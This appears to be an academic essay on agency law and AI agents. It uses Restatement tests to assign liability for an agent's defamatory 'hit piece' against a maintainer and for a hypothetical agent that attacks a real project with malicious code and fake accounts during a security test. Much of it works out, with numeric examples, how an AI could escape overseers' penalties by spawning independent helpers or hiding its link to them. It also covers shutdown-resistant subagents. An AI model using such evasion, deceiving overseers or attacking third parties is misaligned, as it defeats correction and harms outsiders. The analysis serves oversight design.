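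Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, but this text is not a direct record of the agent's state of mind. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which irrelevant features of a question, such as the position of the correct option in earlier examples, influenced models' answers but never appeared in their written explanations. An agent that writes "this will help the user win customers" may therefore have posted the story for some other reason. The text still deserves some weight because the agent wrote it before anyone sued, whereas most human testimony about motive comes afterward. If the text describes a harmful step that the agent then takes, the step was probably not an accident.

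The most promising evidence comes from repeated runs. An AI agent can often be restarted from the same point many times with one fact changed, but Gonzalez cannot be sent back to the red light in Maine. Suppose the merchant's agent posts the false story in 40 of 100 runs when its task is to win back customers, and in 2 of 100 when its task is to check invoices. Roughly 38 of the 40 stories would then be due to the sales task. This is Geistfeld's comparison with the background risk, which a jury can only guess at for a human employee.

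A job can cause an act that does nothing for the employer, as when a trucker loses his temper in traffic, so showing that the job caused an act doesn't establish the act's purpose. To test for purpose, one should also vary whether the act could help the employer. If the agent still posts the story after learning that no customer will ever see it, it probably wasn't posting it to win customers.

Such tests would need many runs, because AI agents vary a lot from one run to the next. Cheong and colleagues cite a study in which the same model processed up to thirty times as much text on one run of a coding task as on another. Even with many runs, the result would be only a probability about the run that caused the harm. Someone must also have kept the same version of the model, its memory and its surroundings. And a model that recognizes a replay as a test may behave differently.

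### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 a volunteer software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personalized "hit piece" about him online after he rejected its proposed change to the code. According to Yao, the agent's operator had given it wide freedom to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and write blog posts. The operator gave it few instructions and did not read the post before it appeared.

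Suppose that the post contained false statements of fact, and that a court treated the agent as the operator's employee. Under Section 228, the maintainer could easily show that the post met the requirements for kind of work and for time and place, because writing blog posts about its coding was part of the agent's job and it had permission to do so at any hour. Purpose would be harder to show. If the agent was trying to pressure the maintainer into accepting its code, it was serving the operator's goal by improper means, like the London bus driver who blocked a rival. If the post was only retaliation, it would be closer to Gonzalez's attack on the other motorist, and the operator would not be liable.

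Even an AI with no life outside its work could write the kind of post that people write out of a grudge, without any plan to get the code accepted, because it has learned from plenty of such writing. If the logs showed a draft asking the maintainer to reconsider, or a renewed proposal soon after publication, that would suggest that it was trying to pressure him. Replays could test whether the agent still wrote such posts when the rejection was final. If the evidence remained evenly balanced, the maintainer would lose, because under Section 228 he has to prove purpose.

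He would have a better chance under Section 7.07. The operator had assigned both the blogging and the replies to comments, and the attack grew out of a dispute over the agent's work. This is similar to the case of the restaurant manager who slams his fist into the trays while handling a complaint. The operator's best argument would be that a personal attack is extreme enough to be a departure from the work, as the Maine court decided about the racial slur in *Vargas*. But Mosley's job was to serve food, while this agent's job included publishing its opinions, so the attack is less clearly a departure.

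Yao divides the incident into stages. On this account, the agent began by pursuing the operator's goal and moved toward drift when it wrote the attack, but publishing the attack again raised a question of unauthorized means. The division is awkward because a defamatory post harms nobody until someone publishes it. Yao's own rule classifies an incident by its harmful step, which here is publication, so the classification again depends on whether the post was a means of getting the code accepted.

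Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, prefer to avoid the question of an AI's motives. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look for ways to prevent them in software, for example through the interfaces that programs use to request actions from other systems. An interface that held every post until the operator approved it would have stopped this post, whatever its purpose. This is good advice for operators, but it does not help a maintainer attacked by an agent that had no such restriction, although the lack of one may be evidence that the operator was careless.

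### A security test that reaches a real project

Purpose would be easier to establish in the following hypothetical case. A company gives an AI agent a test in which it must break into a practice system, leaves the agent connected to the internet, and switches off its safeguards against hacking. To complete the test, the agent submits malicious code to a real software project and creates fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

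Suppose the code damages the computers of people who use the software, and they sue the company. To apply the two rules, imagine that a human security tester employed by the company had done the same things in order to complete the test.

Under Section 228, attacking software is the general kind of work that a security tester does, and the tester worked during the test with the access provided for it. He had no right to attack the target he chose, but he attacked it to finish his employer's task, which satisfies the purpose requirement. The requirement about force would not apply in most states because he used none. A court in the District of Columbia would ask whether the employer could have foreseen the wrong, and the open internet connection and missing safeguards would count heavily against the company. Under Section 7.07, the attack was a bad way of doing assigned work, and the exclusion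 for independent conduct would not apply because he meant to serve his employer.

Suppose the company then replays the test, tells the agent that the target belongs to a real, unrelated person, and finds that it attacks just as often. A human tester who went ahead after such a warning could not claim he thought the target was imaginary. But his awareness of the harm would not help his employer avoid liability, since an employee can knowingly do wrong for the employer's benefit. These replays would be weaker evidence about why the agent attacked. Better evidence would be whether it stopped attacking when attacks could no longer help it complete the test.

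If the attack was a means of completing the test, it meets the purpose-to-serve test, however harmful it was. The dishonesty of the fake accounts would be no defense either. If a salesman lies to close a sale, his employer is liable because the lie was for the sale.

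## Whether the test would reward an AI for creating helpers with purposes of their own

The agent in that security test did the lying itself, but AI agents also hand work to other AIs. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites Kimi K2.5, a model whose makers say it can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. A helper (an AI system that another AI creates, starts or directs) may share its creator's goal or pursue a different one.

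When a helper made by an AI does harm, a court may have to decide whether the AI's human owner must pay. The people who train and oversee the AI must separately decide whether to count the helper's act against the AI. They could borrow the purpose test and count the act only if the helper meant to serve the AI. With that rule, the AI might quite easily escape a penalty through a helper, though owners can't very easily escape liability that way under current law.

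### Helpers and the human owner

Agency law has long had rules for agents who appoint other agents. Section 3.15 of the 2006 Restatement defines a subagent as a person an agent appoints to do work the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The subagent is an agent of both the principal and the appointing agent, who is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. *What Is the Liability of a Subagent*, an unsigned explainer, gives the example of a homeowner who hires a real estate agent, whose assistant then does part of the work.

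An AI's helper is not a subagent in this sense, because neither the AI nor the helper is a legal person. The American Law Institute's definition of agency also requires an agent to consent, and Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, doubt that current AI agents can. A court today would probably treat the helper as the owner's equipment, whatever purposes it had, and the coal merchant's rival would still have to prove carelessness or a defective product.

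The carelessness would usually be in supervision. Gabison and Xian explain that someone who picks an unsuitable AI agent for a task may be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then picks other AIs for parts of the task, the owner did not choose them, so a claim of negligent supervision fits better. A merchant who let his sales agent start helpers without restriction, and never checked what they did, would have trouble showing that he took reasonable care.

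If courts began to treat AIs as employees, helpers with purposes of their own would do more to protect owners from liability. The rival would then have to show that the helper meant to serve the merchant, or at least the sales agent in its work for him. If the helper meant to serve neither, its acts would be outside the scope of employment under Section 228, and the merchant would not be vicariously liable for them. He could still be liable if he had intended the result or been careless.

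Arbel and colleagues propose preventing this with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. Every official act of the A-corp would carry its digital credential, and any act under that credential would count as the A-corp's own. They contrast this with the rule for human employees in Section 228(2). An A-corp could not argue that one of its helpers had acted for itself, because the law would not recognize the helper as a separate actor. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, as shareholders do.

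### The argument that an AI would gain

Suppose the people who oversee an AI lower its training score, or restrict what it may do, whenever they attribute a forbidden result to it. If they use the purpose test to attribute the acts of helpers, one can argue as follows:

1. The AI would gain from some forbidden result, and its overseers will penalize it if they attribute that result to it.
2. They attribute a helper's act to the AI only if the helper meant, at least in part, to serve the AI.
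3. The AI can create a helper that is fairly likely to bring about the result for reasons of its own.
4. With such a helper, the AI can therefore get the result without the penalty.

Training makes high-scoring behavior more common, so an AI that happened to start such helpers during training, and scored well when it did, would tend to start more of them without having to reason out the benefit. A capable AI might also work out the benefit after training. Arbel and colleagues argue that goal-directed systems adjust to legal penalties as they do to any other disincentive, whether or not they are conscious.

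The argument assumes that the AI gains from the result no matter who brings it about. That would be true of an AI that overseers score on outcomes, such as sales, but some goals require the AI to act itself. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it, and Arbel and colleagues think that an AI trained to be helpful might similarly want to do the helping itself. Such an AI would gain nothing from an independent helper's success.

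An AI differs most from a human employer at the third step. An employer who wants a rival's windows broken has to find somebody who already has a grudge, whereas an AI can write a goal into its helper's instructions. One sentence in a prompt may be enough to give the helper a purpose that its creator doesn't share. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of the same AI, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen, and they can't say whether the two would cooperate or compete.

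The purpose test developed for employees whose motives the employer had not created. An AI that creates a helper can choose the helper's motive and write most of the evidence of that motive. It could easily add an instruction such as "do this for your own score, not for me."

A human employer who hired a vandal hoping he would attack a rival would be liable for intending the result, or at least for careless hiring, whatever the vandal's purpose was. The argument therefore shows a danger in copying the purpose test without the rules that surround it, but it is a weak objection to the law of employers and employees as a whole.

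### An example with numbers

Suppose the merchant's sales agent earns points for winning back customers, and would gain 100 if the rival's ordering website went down during the first cold week of winter. Its overseers forbid attacks on websites and deduct 300 points for any attack they attribute to the agent. They have an even chance of discovering enough to do so. If the attack happens and the rule attributes it to the agent, the agent expects to lose 150 points (0.5 × 300).

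The agent could start a loyal helper, which would attack the site in order to bring in customers and would succeed 90 percent of the time. The purpose test attributes its act to the agent, which can expect:

0.9 × (100 − 150) = −45

Doing nothing is worth 0, so the rule deters the agent from using the loyal helper.

Alternatively, the agent could start an independent helper whose only goal is to knock as many poorly protected websites offline as it can. This helper has no interest in coal. It takes down the rival's site in time only 40 percent of the time, and it wastes 15 points' worth of the agent's computing budget on other targets. Because it isn't trying to serve the agent, the purpose test does not attribute its act to the agent, which can expect:

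0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25

This is better than doing nothing. Now suppose the overseers count the result against the agent because it created the helper. The independent helper is then worth:

0.4 × (100 − 150) − 15 = −35

The agent now does best by leaving the rival's website alone.

With no penalties, the loyal helper would be worth 90 points and the independent one 25, so the agent would choose the loyal one. The purpose test makes it switch to the independent one, which lowers the chance of an attack on the rival from 90 to 40 percent. But the independent helper also attacks other people's websites, and none of that harm affects the agent's score.

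A larger penalty would not solve the problem. If the deduction were 3,000 points, the loyal helper would be worth −1,260, but the independent helper would still be worth 25. Better detection could even cause the agent to switch to the independent helper. If the overseers discovered only one attack in five, the loyal helper would be worth 36 points and the agent would prefer it. If they discovered more than about 24 percent of attacks, the agent would prefer the independent helper.

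The agent needs a fairly predictable helper, because one that succeeded less than 15 percent of the time would not be worth creating. The agent also needs the overseers to believe that the helper is independent. The helper would no longer be worth creating if, in more than about 42 percent of the attacks they discovered, the overseers concluded that it had been serving the agent. They might well conclude that if they saw in the logs that the agent had looked up the rival's website just before it wrote the helper's goal. But that is evidence of the agent's purpose in creating the helper, which the helper may know nothing about, and the purpose test depends on the helper's own purpose.

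### The helper under Sections 228 and 7.07

Applying the two Restatements requires treating the sales agent as the employer and the helper as the employee. Under section 228, the independent helper's attack clearly does not count against the agent, because the helper has no purpose to serve the agent. This is true even if the agent started the helper to attack websites.

A slight wish to help the agent would change that result in most states, because a partial purpose is enough. In the District of Columbia, a jury could still find the purpose too small to matter. Under a training rule that copied the District's version, the agent could therefore give the helper a little interest in coal sales, which might raise its chance of success, and the agent might still avoid the penalty.

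Section 7.07 makes liability harder to escape. Its text covers assigned work, and an agent that builds a helper to attack websites has arguably assigned it that work. If so, the helper's motive is irrelevant on a literal reading. The agent could argue that giving a helper a goal is different from giving it a task. That defense is weak if the agent also supplied a list of coal merchants' websites, and stronger if it supplied nothing and relied on the helper to find the rival's site.

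Section 7.07 also covers conduct under the employer's control. If the agent could stop or redirect the helper at any moment, the attack was probably under the agent's control. Arizona and Maine disagree about whether control defeats the exclusion for an independent course of conduct, so such an attack would count against the agent under Arizona's wording but might not under Maine's.

Overseers might prefer Arizona's version for that reason, but under it the agent could still avoid the penalty by starting an independent helper that it had no power to stop. Such a helper is likely to be more dangerous than one the agent can switch off.

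### Why an AI might still want loyal helpers

An independent helper is also a risk to the AI that creates it. Arbel and colleagues start from the observation that an AI needs resources for almost any goal, above all the computing power it runs on. An AI risks losing its resources if it shares control of them with a helper that has other plans.

In an A-corp, the managing AI would hold a master key and could issue limited permissions to others. It might let one helper inspect network settings but not change them, and let another spend up to $100. If the manager gave full control to an AI with different goals, that AI could spend everything, and the manager would have no legal remedy. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect managers to give an AI broad powers only when they are confident that it shares their goals. They expect A-corps whose managers misjudge this to run out of money and disappear.

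This is a good reason to doubt that AIs would create powerful independent helpers. In the example, the helper's own projects lost the agent 15 points. If the helper could reach more of the agent's budget and wasted 45 points, creating it would be worth −5 (40 − 45) even under the purpose test.

The reason is weaker for helpers with little power. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to give narrow permissions even to AIs they suspect of having very different goals, in exchange for useful work. Some harm takes few resources. A helper with a small computing allowance and no access to the agent's money might still be able to take down a badly protected website.

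Under their scheme, the helper's attack would count against the A-corp if the helper used its credential. To avoid this, the sales agent would have to run the helper outside the A-corp, where it would have difficulty buying computing power because sellers would prefer customers they could sue. The agent could also try to set up a second A-corp for the helper. Arbel and colleagues reply in a footnote that the costs of registering and funding each A-corp would discourage this. But in the example, the agent would still come out ahead if those costs were below 25 points.

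They also want penalties to follow goals, and explain why using the example of twins, Anna and Betty. If everyone blames Anna for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as either of them succeeds, the law has to punish both.

That principle does not work well on its own for the website attack. The sales agent and the helper have different goals, so the overseers would treat them as separate and penalize only the helper. Like Betty in the first version of the story, the agent would see the penalty fall on something it doesn't care about. Neither twin made the other, so the story leaves out the most important fact here, that the agent made the helper.

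### Evidence that people delegate to avoid blame

There is good evidence that people use delegation in this way. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had students in Zurich divide 20 points in groups of four. One player, the decider, could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair one, with 9 each for the decider and a second player and 1 each for the other two. The decider could also leave the choice to the second player. In some groups, one of the two disadvantaged players could then give up a point to deduct up to seven from the others.

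Deciders who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When they delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, deciders lost only 1.31 points, while the second player lost 3.96. The share of deciders who delegated was 17 percent when nobody could punish and 56 percent when punishment was possible.

The second player resembles the independent helper, because the decider could not give orders but could count on the second player's interest in getting 9 points instead of 5. About 40 percent of the second players who were given the choice chose the unfair split. Deciders earned the most by delegating, averaging 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split themselves and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When other students played the game ten times, the share who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five.

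In another version, the decider could hand the choice to a computerized die with a 40 percent chance of choosing the unfair split. Deciders lost 2.98 points when the die chose it, compared with 4.64 when they chose it themselves. The die protected them somewhat, but much less than a person did. This suggests that people shift more blame onto a delegate that seems to make its own decisions. An AI helper might therefore deflect more blame than a simple program, though the experiment did not test this directly.

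People can blame a delegate who had no real choice. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports that deciders were punished less when they delegated to someone who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. The delegate was punished more than if the decider had chosen directly.

Delegation doesn't always protect the person who delegates. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame*, either the decision maker or a spokesperson announced a decision. When a spokesperson announced an unfair decision and blame could be shifted, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily. But the decision maker had still made the decision and delegated only the announcement.

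Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied delegation to machines. Participants in the United States saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it. In the first study, which had 597 participants, the share who were honest depended heavily on how they instructed the program:

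| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of examples for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues think people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to spell out the lie. The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the effect, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, and someone who moved it one notch toward profit was counted as a partial cheat.

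In a supplementary study, participants picked an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the helper argument because participants cheated by choosing an agent that already tended to cheat.

When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions to machines and to humans. Across the die task and a tax game, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four now-outdated language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95 percent of such instructions in the die task and 60 percent in the tax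 game. A human subordinate's conscience had partly protected against bad orders, and these models offered less protection.

Nobody in the die task faced a penalty for cheating, so Köbis and colleagues were measuring people's reluctance to feel or look dishonest, not their fear of punishment. The amounts were also tiny, at most 60 cents for all ten rolls. In the Zurich experiment, other players did decide on punishment, but they did so case by case and could blame the decider as much as they liked. Under a fixed purpose test, the decider would have been safe whenever the delegate acted for its own reasons.

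Delegating to machines can also make people behave better. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), people who delegated to artificial agents cooperated more in a game about avoiding a shared loss. The effect of delegation probably depends on what people stand to gain. In all of these experiments, a human decided whether to delegate, so the results make the helper argument more plausible but can't show that an AI would respond to a purpose test the same way.

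### Subagents in alignment research

AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, have found similar problems with other safety rules. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) looks for a way to make an AI accept being shut down. One requirement is that the AI have an incentive to create other agents only if they would also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, its helpers could keep running after people switched off the original AI.

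They examined a method that compensates the AI for being shut down, so that it has nothing to gain by causing or preventing the shutdown. The method fails when the AI creates helpers. In their example, an AI writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction project. Making the machines stop on a shutdown command would take slightly more work, and the AI will not do it because the compensation cancels out whatever it would lose by leaving them running.

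The AI that Soares and colleagues modeled is indifferent to whether people can stop its helpers, whereas an AI under a purpose test would have a reason to create helpers whose acts nobody would attribute to it. But their model was a simple mathematical one of a perfectly rational agent, and the AIs that companies now train may not behave so consistently.

Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) argues that subagents can undermine some impact penalties, which are meant to keep an AI from changing the world too much or gaining too much power. If a penalty depends on how much power the AI itself has, for example, the AI may be able to put the power in a subagent instead. Penalties that depend directly on changes in the world are harder to avoid this way. The purpose test has the same kind of weakness as the power-based penalty because it depends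 on the helper's purpose, which the AI that creates the helper can choose.

### Other ways to attribute a helper's acts

Overseers could instead attribute a helper's acts to an AI because the AI created the helper, controlled it, or could foresee the result. The table applies each rule to the website example, assuming that a helper is just as likely to succeed if the agent can't stop it and that a 40 percent chance of an attack counts as foreseeable.

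| When the attack counts against the agent | Value of a loyal helper | Value of an independent helper | Agent's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The helper meant to serve the agent | −45 | 25 | Independent helper |
| The agent created the helper | −45 | −35 | No helper |
| The agent can control the helper | −45, or 90 if the agent can't stop it | −35, or 25 if the agent can't stop it | Loyal helper that it can't stop |
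| The helper meant to serve the agent, or the agent can control it | −45 | −35, or 25 if the agent can't stop it | Independent helper that it can't stop |
| The agent could foresee the attack | −45 | −35 | No helper |

Control works badly as the only condition because an agent could create a loyal helper, give up the power to stop it, and still get the full benefit with no penalty. Adding purpose as an alternative ground, as Arizona's wording in effect does, covers loyal helpers but not independent ones. Overseers could ask whether the agent had control when it started the helper, but nearly every creator has control at that point, so this would be almost the same as attributing a helper's acts to whoever created it.

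Attribution by creation is the simplest rule to apply, because overseers need to know only which AI started which helper. Its main drawback is that it discourages agents from creating useful helpers. Suppose a helper that checks invoices would be worth 10 points to the agent but has a 10 percent chance of causing some harm that nobody could have predicted. With the same penalty and odds of discovery, the agent would expect to lose 15 points (0.1 × 150), so it would not create the helper. Forgoing the helper may be right if it adds that much risk, but is wasteful if the harm would have happened anyway or happens only because an outsider takes over the helper.

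The agent might also get around the definition of "creating" a helper by persuading or paying an existing AI to attack the website. Soares and colleagues considered adding a penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons, but thought it unpromising for a similar reason. An AI that still wants the forbidden result will look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, and would rather build an AI that never had the incentive.

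Attribution by foreseeable result applies whether an agent persuades a helper, pays it or creates it. It is close to Geistfeld's proposal for human employers, since overseers would ask whether starting the helper had increased the risk of the attack. They could sometimes measure this by running a simulation many times with the helper and many times without it. The agent would not be held responsible for the invoice helper's unpredictable accident.

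This rule is the hardest to apply. If it depended on what the agent actually predicted, the agent would do better by not checking what its helpers were likely to do, or by leaving its predictions out of its written reasoning. Overseers could avoid that by asking what a careful agent would have predicted, much as Ayres and Balkin would hold people who use AI to a standard of reasonable care. But overseers would then have to decide how much checking to expect and how large a risk should count, and the results could be as hard to predict as the 2006 drafters feared they would be for human employees.

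The best choice may depend on who bears the penalty. If a human owner has to pay damages, it seems unfair to charge them for accidents nobody could have foreseen, so a foreseeability test is probably worth the added difficulty. In training, the harm from penalizing an AI too often is mostly that it will use fewer helpers than it should. It would then be reasonable to start by attributing a helper's acts to the AI that created it, with an exception for helpers that outsiders have taken over.

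Any of these penalties would also give an AI a reason to hide its connection with a helper. Overseers would need to know who started each helper from records the AI could not alter. The signed permissions that Arbel and colleagues describe would provide such a record for helpers inside an A-corp, because investigators could trace each permission back to the master key. For a helper outside an A-corp, investigators would have to rely on whoever supplied the computing power to learn who started it.
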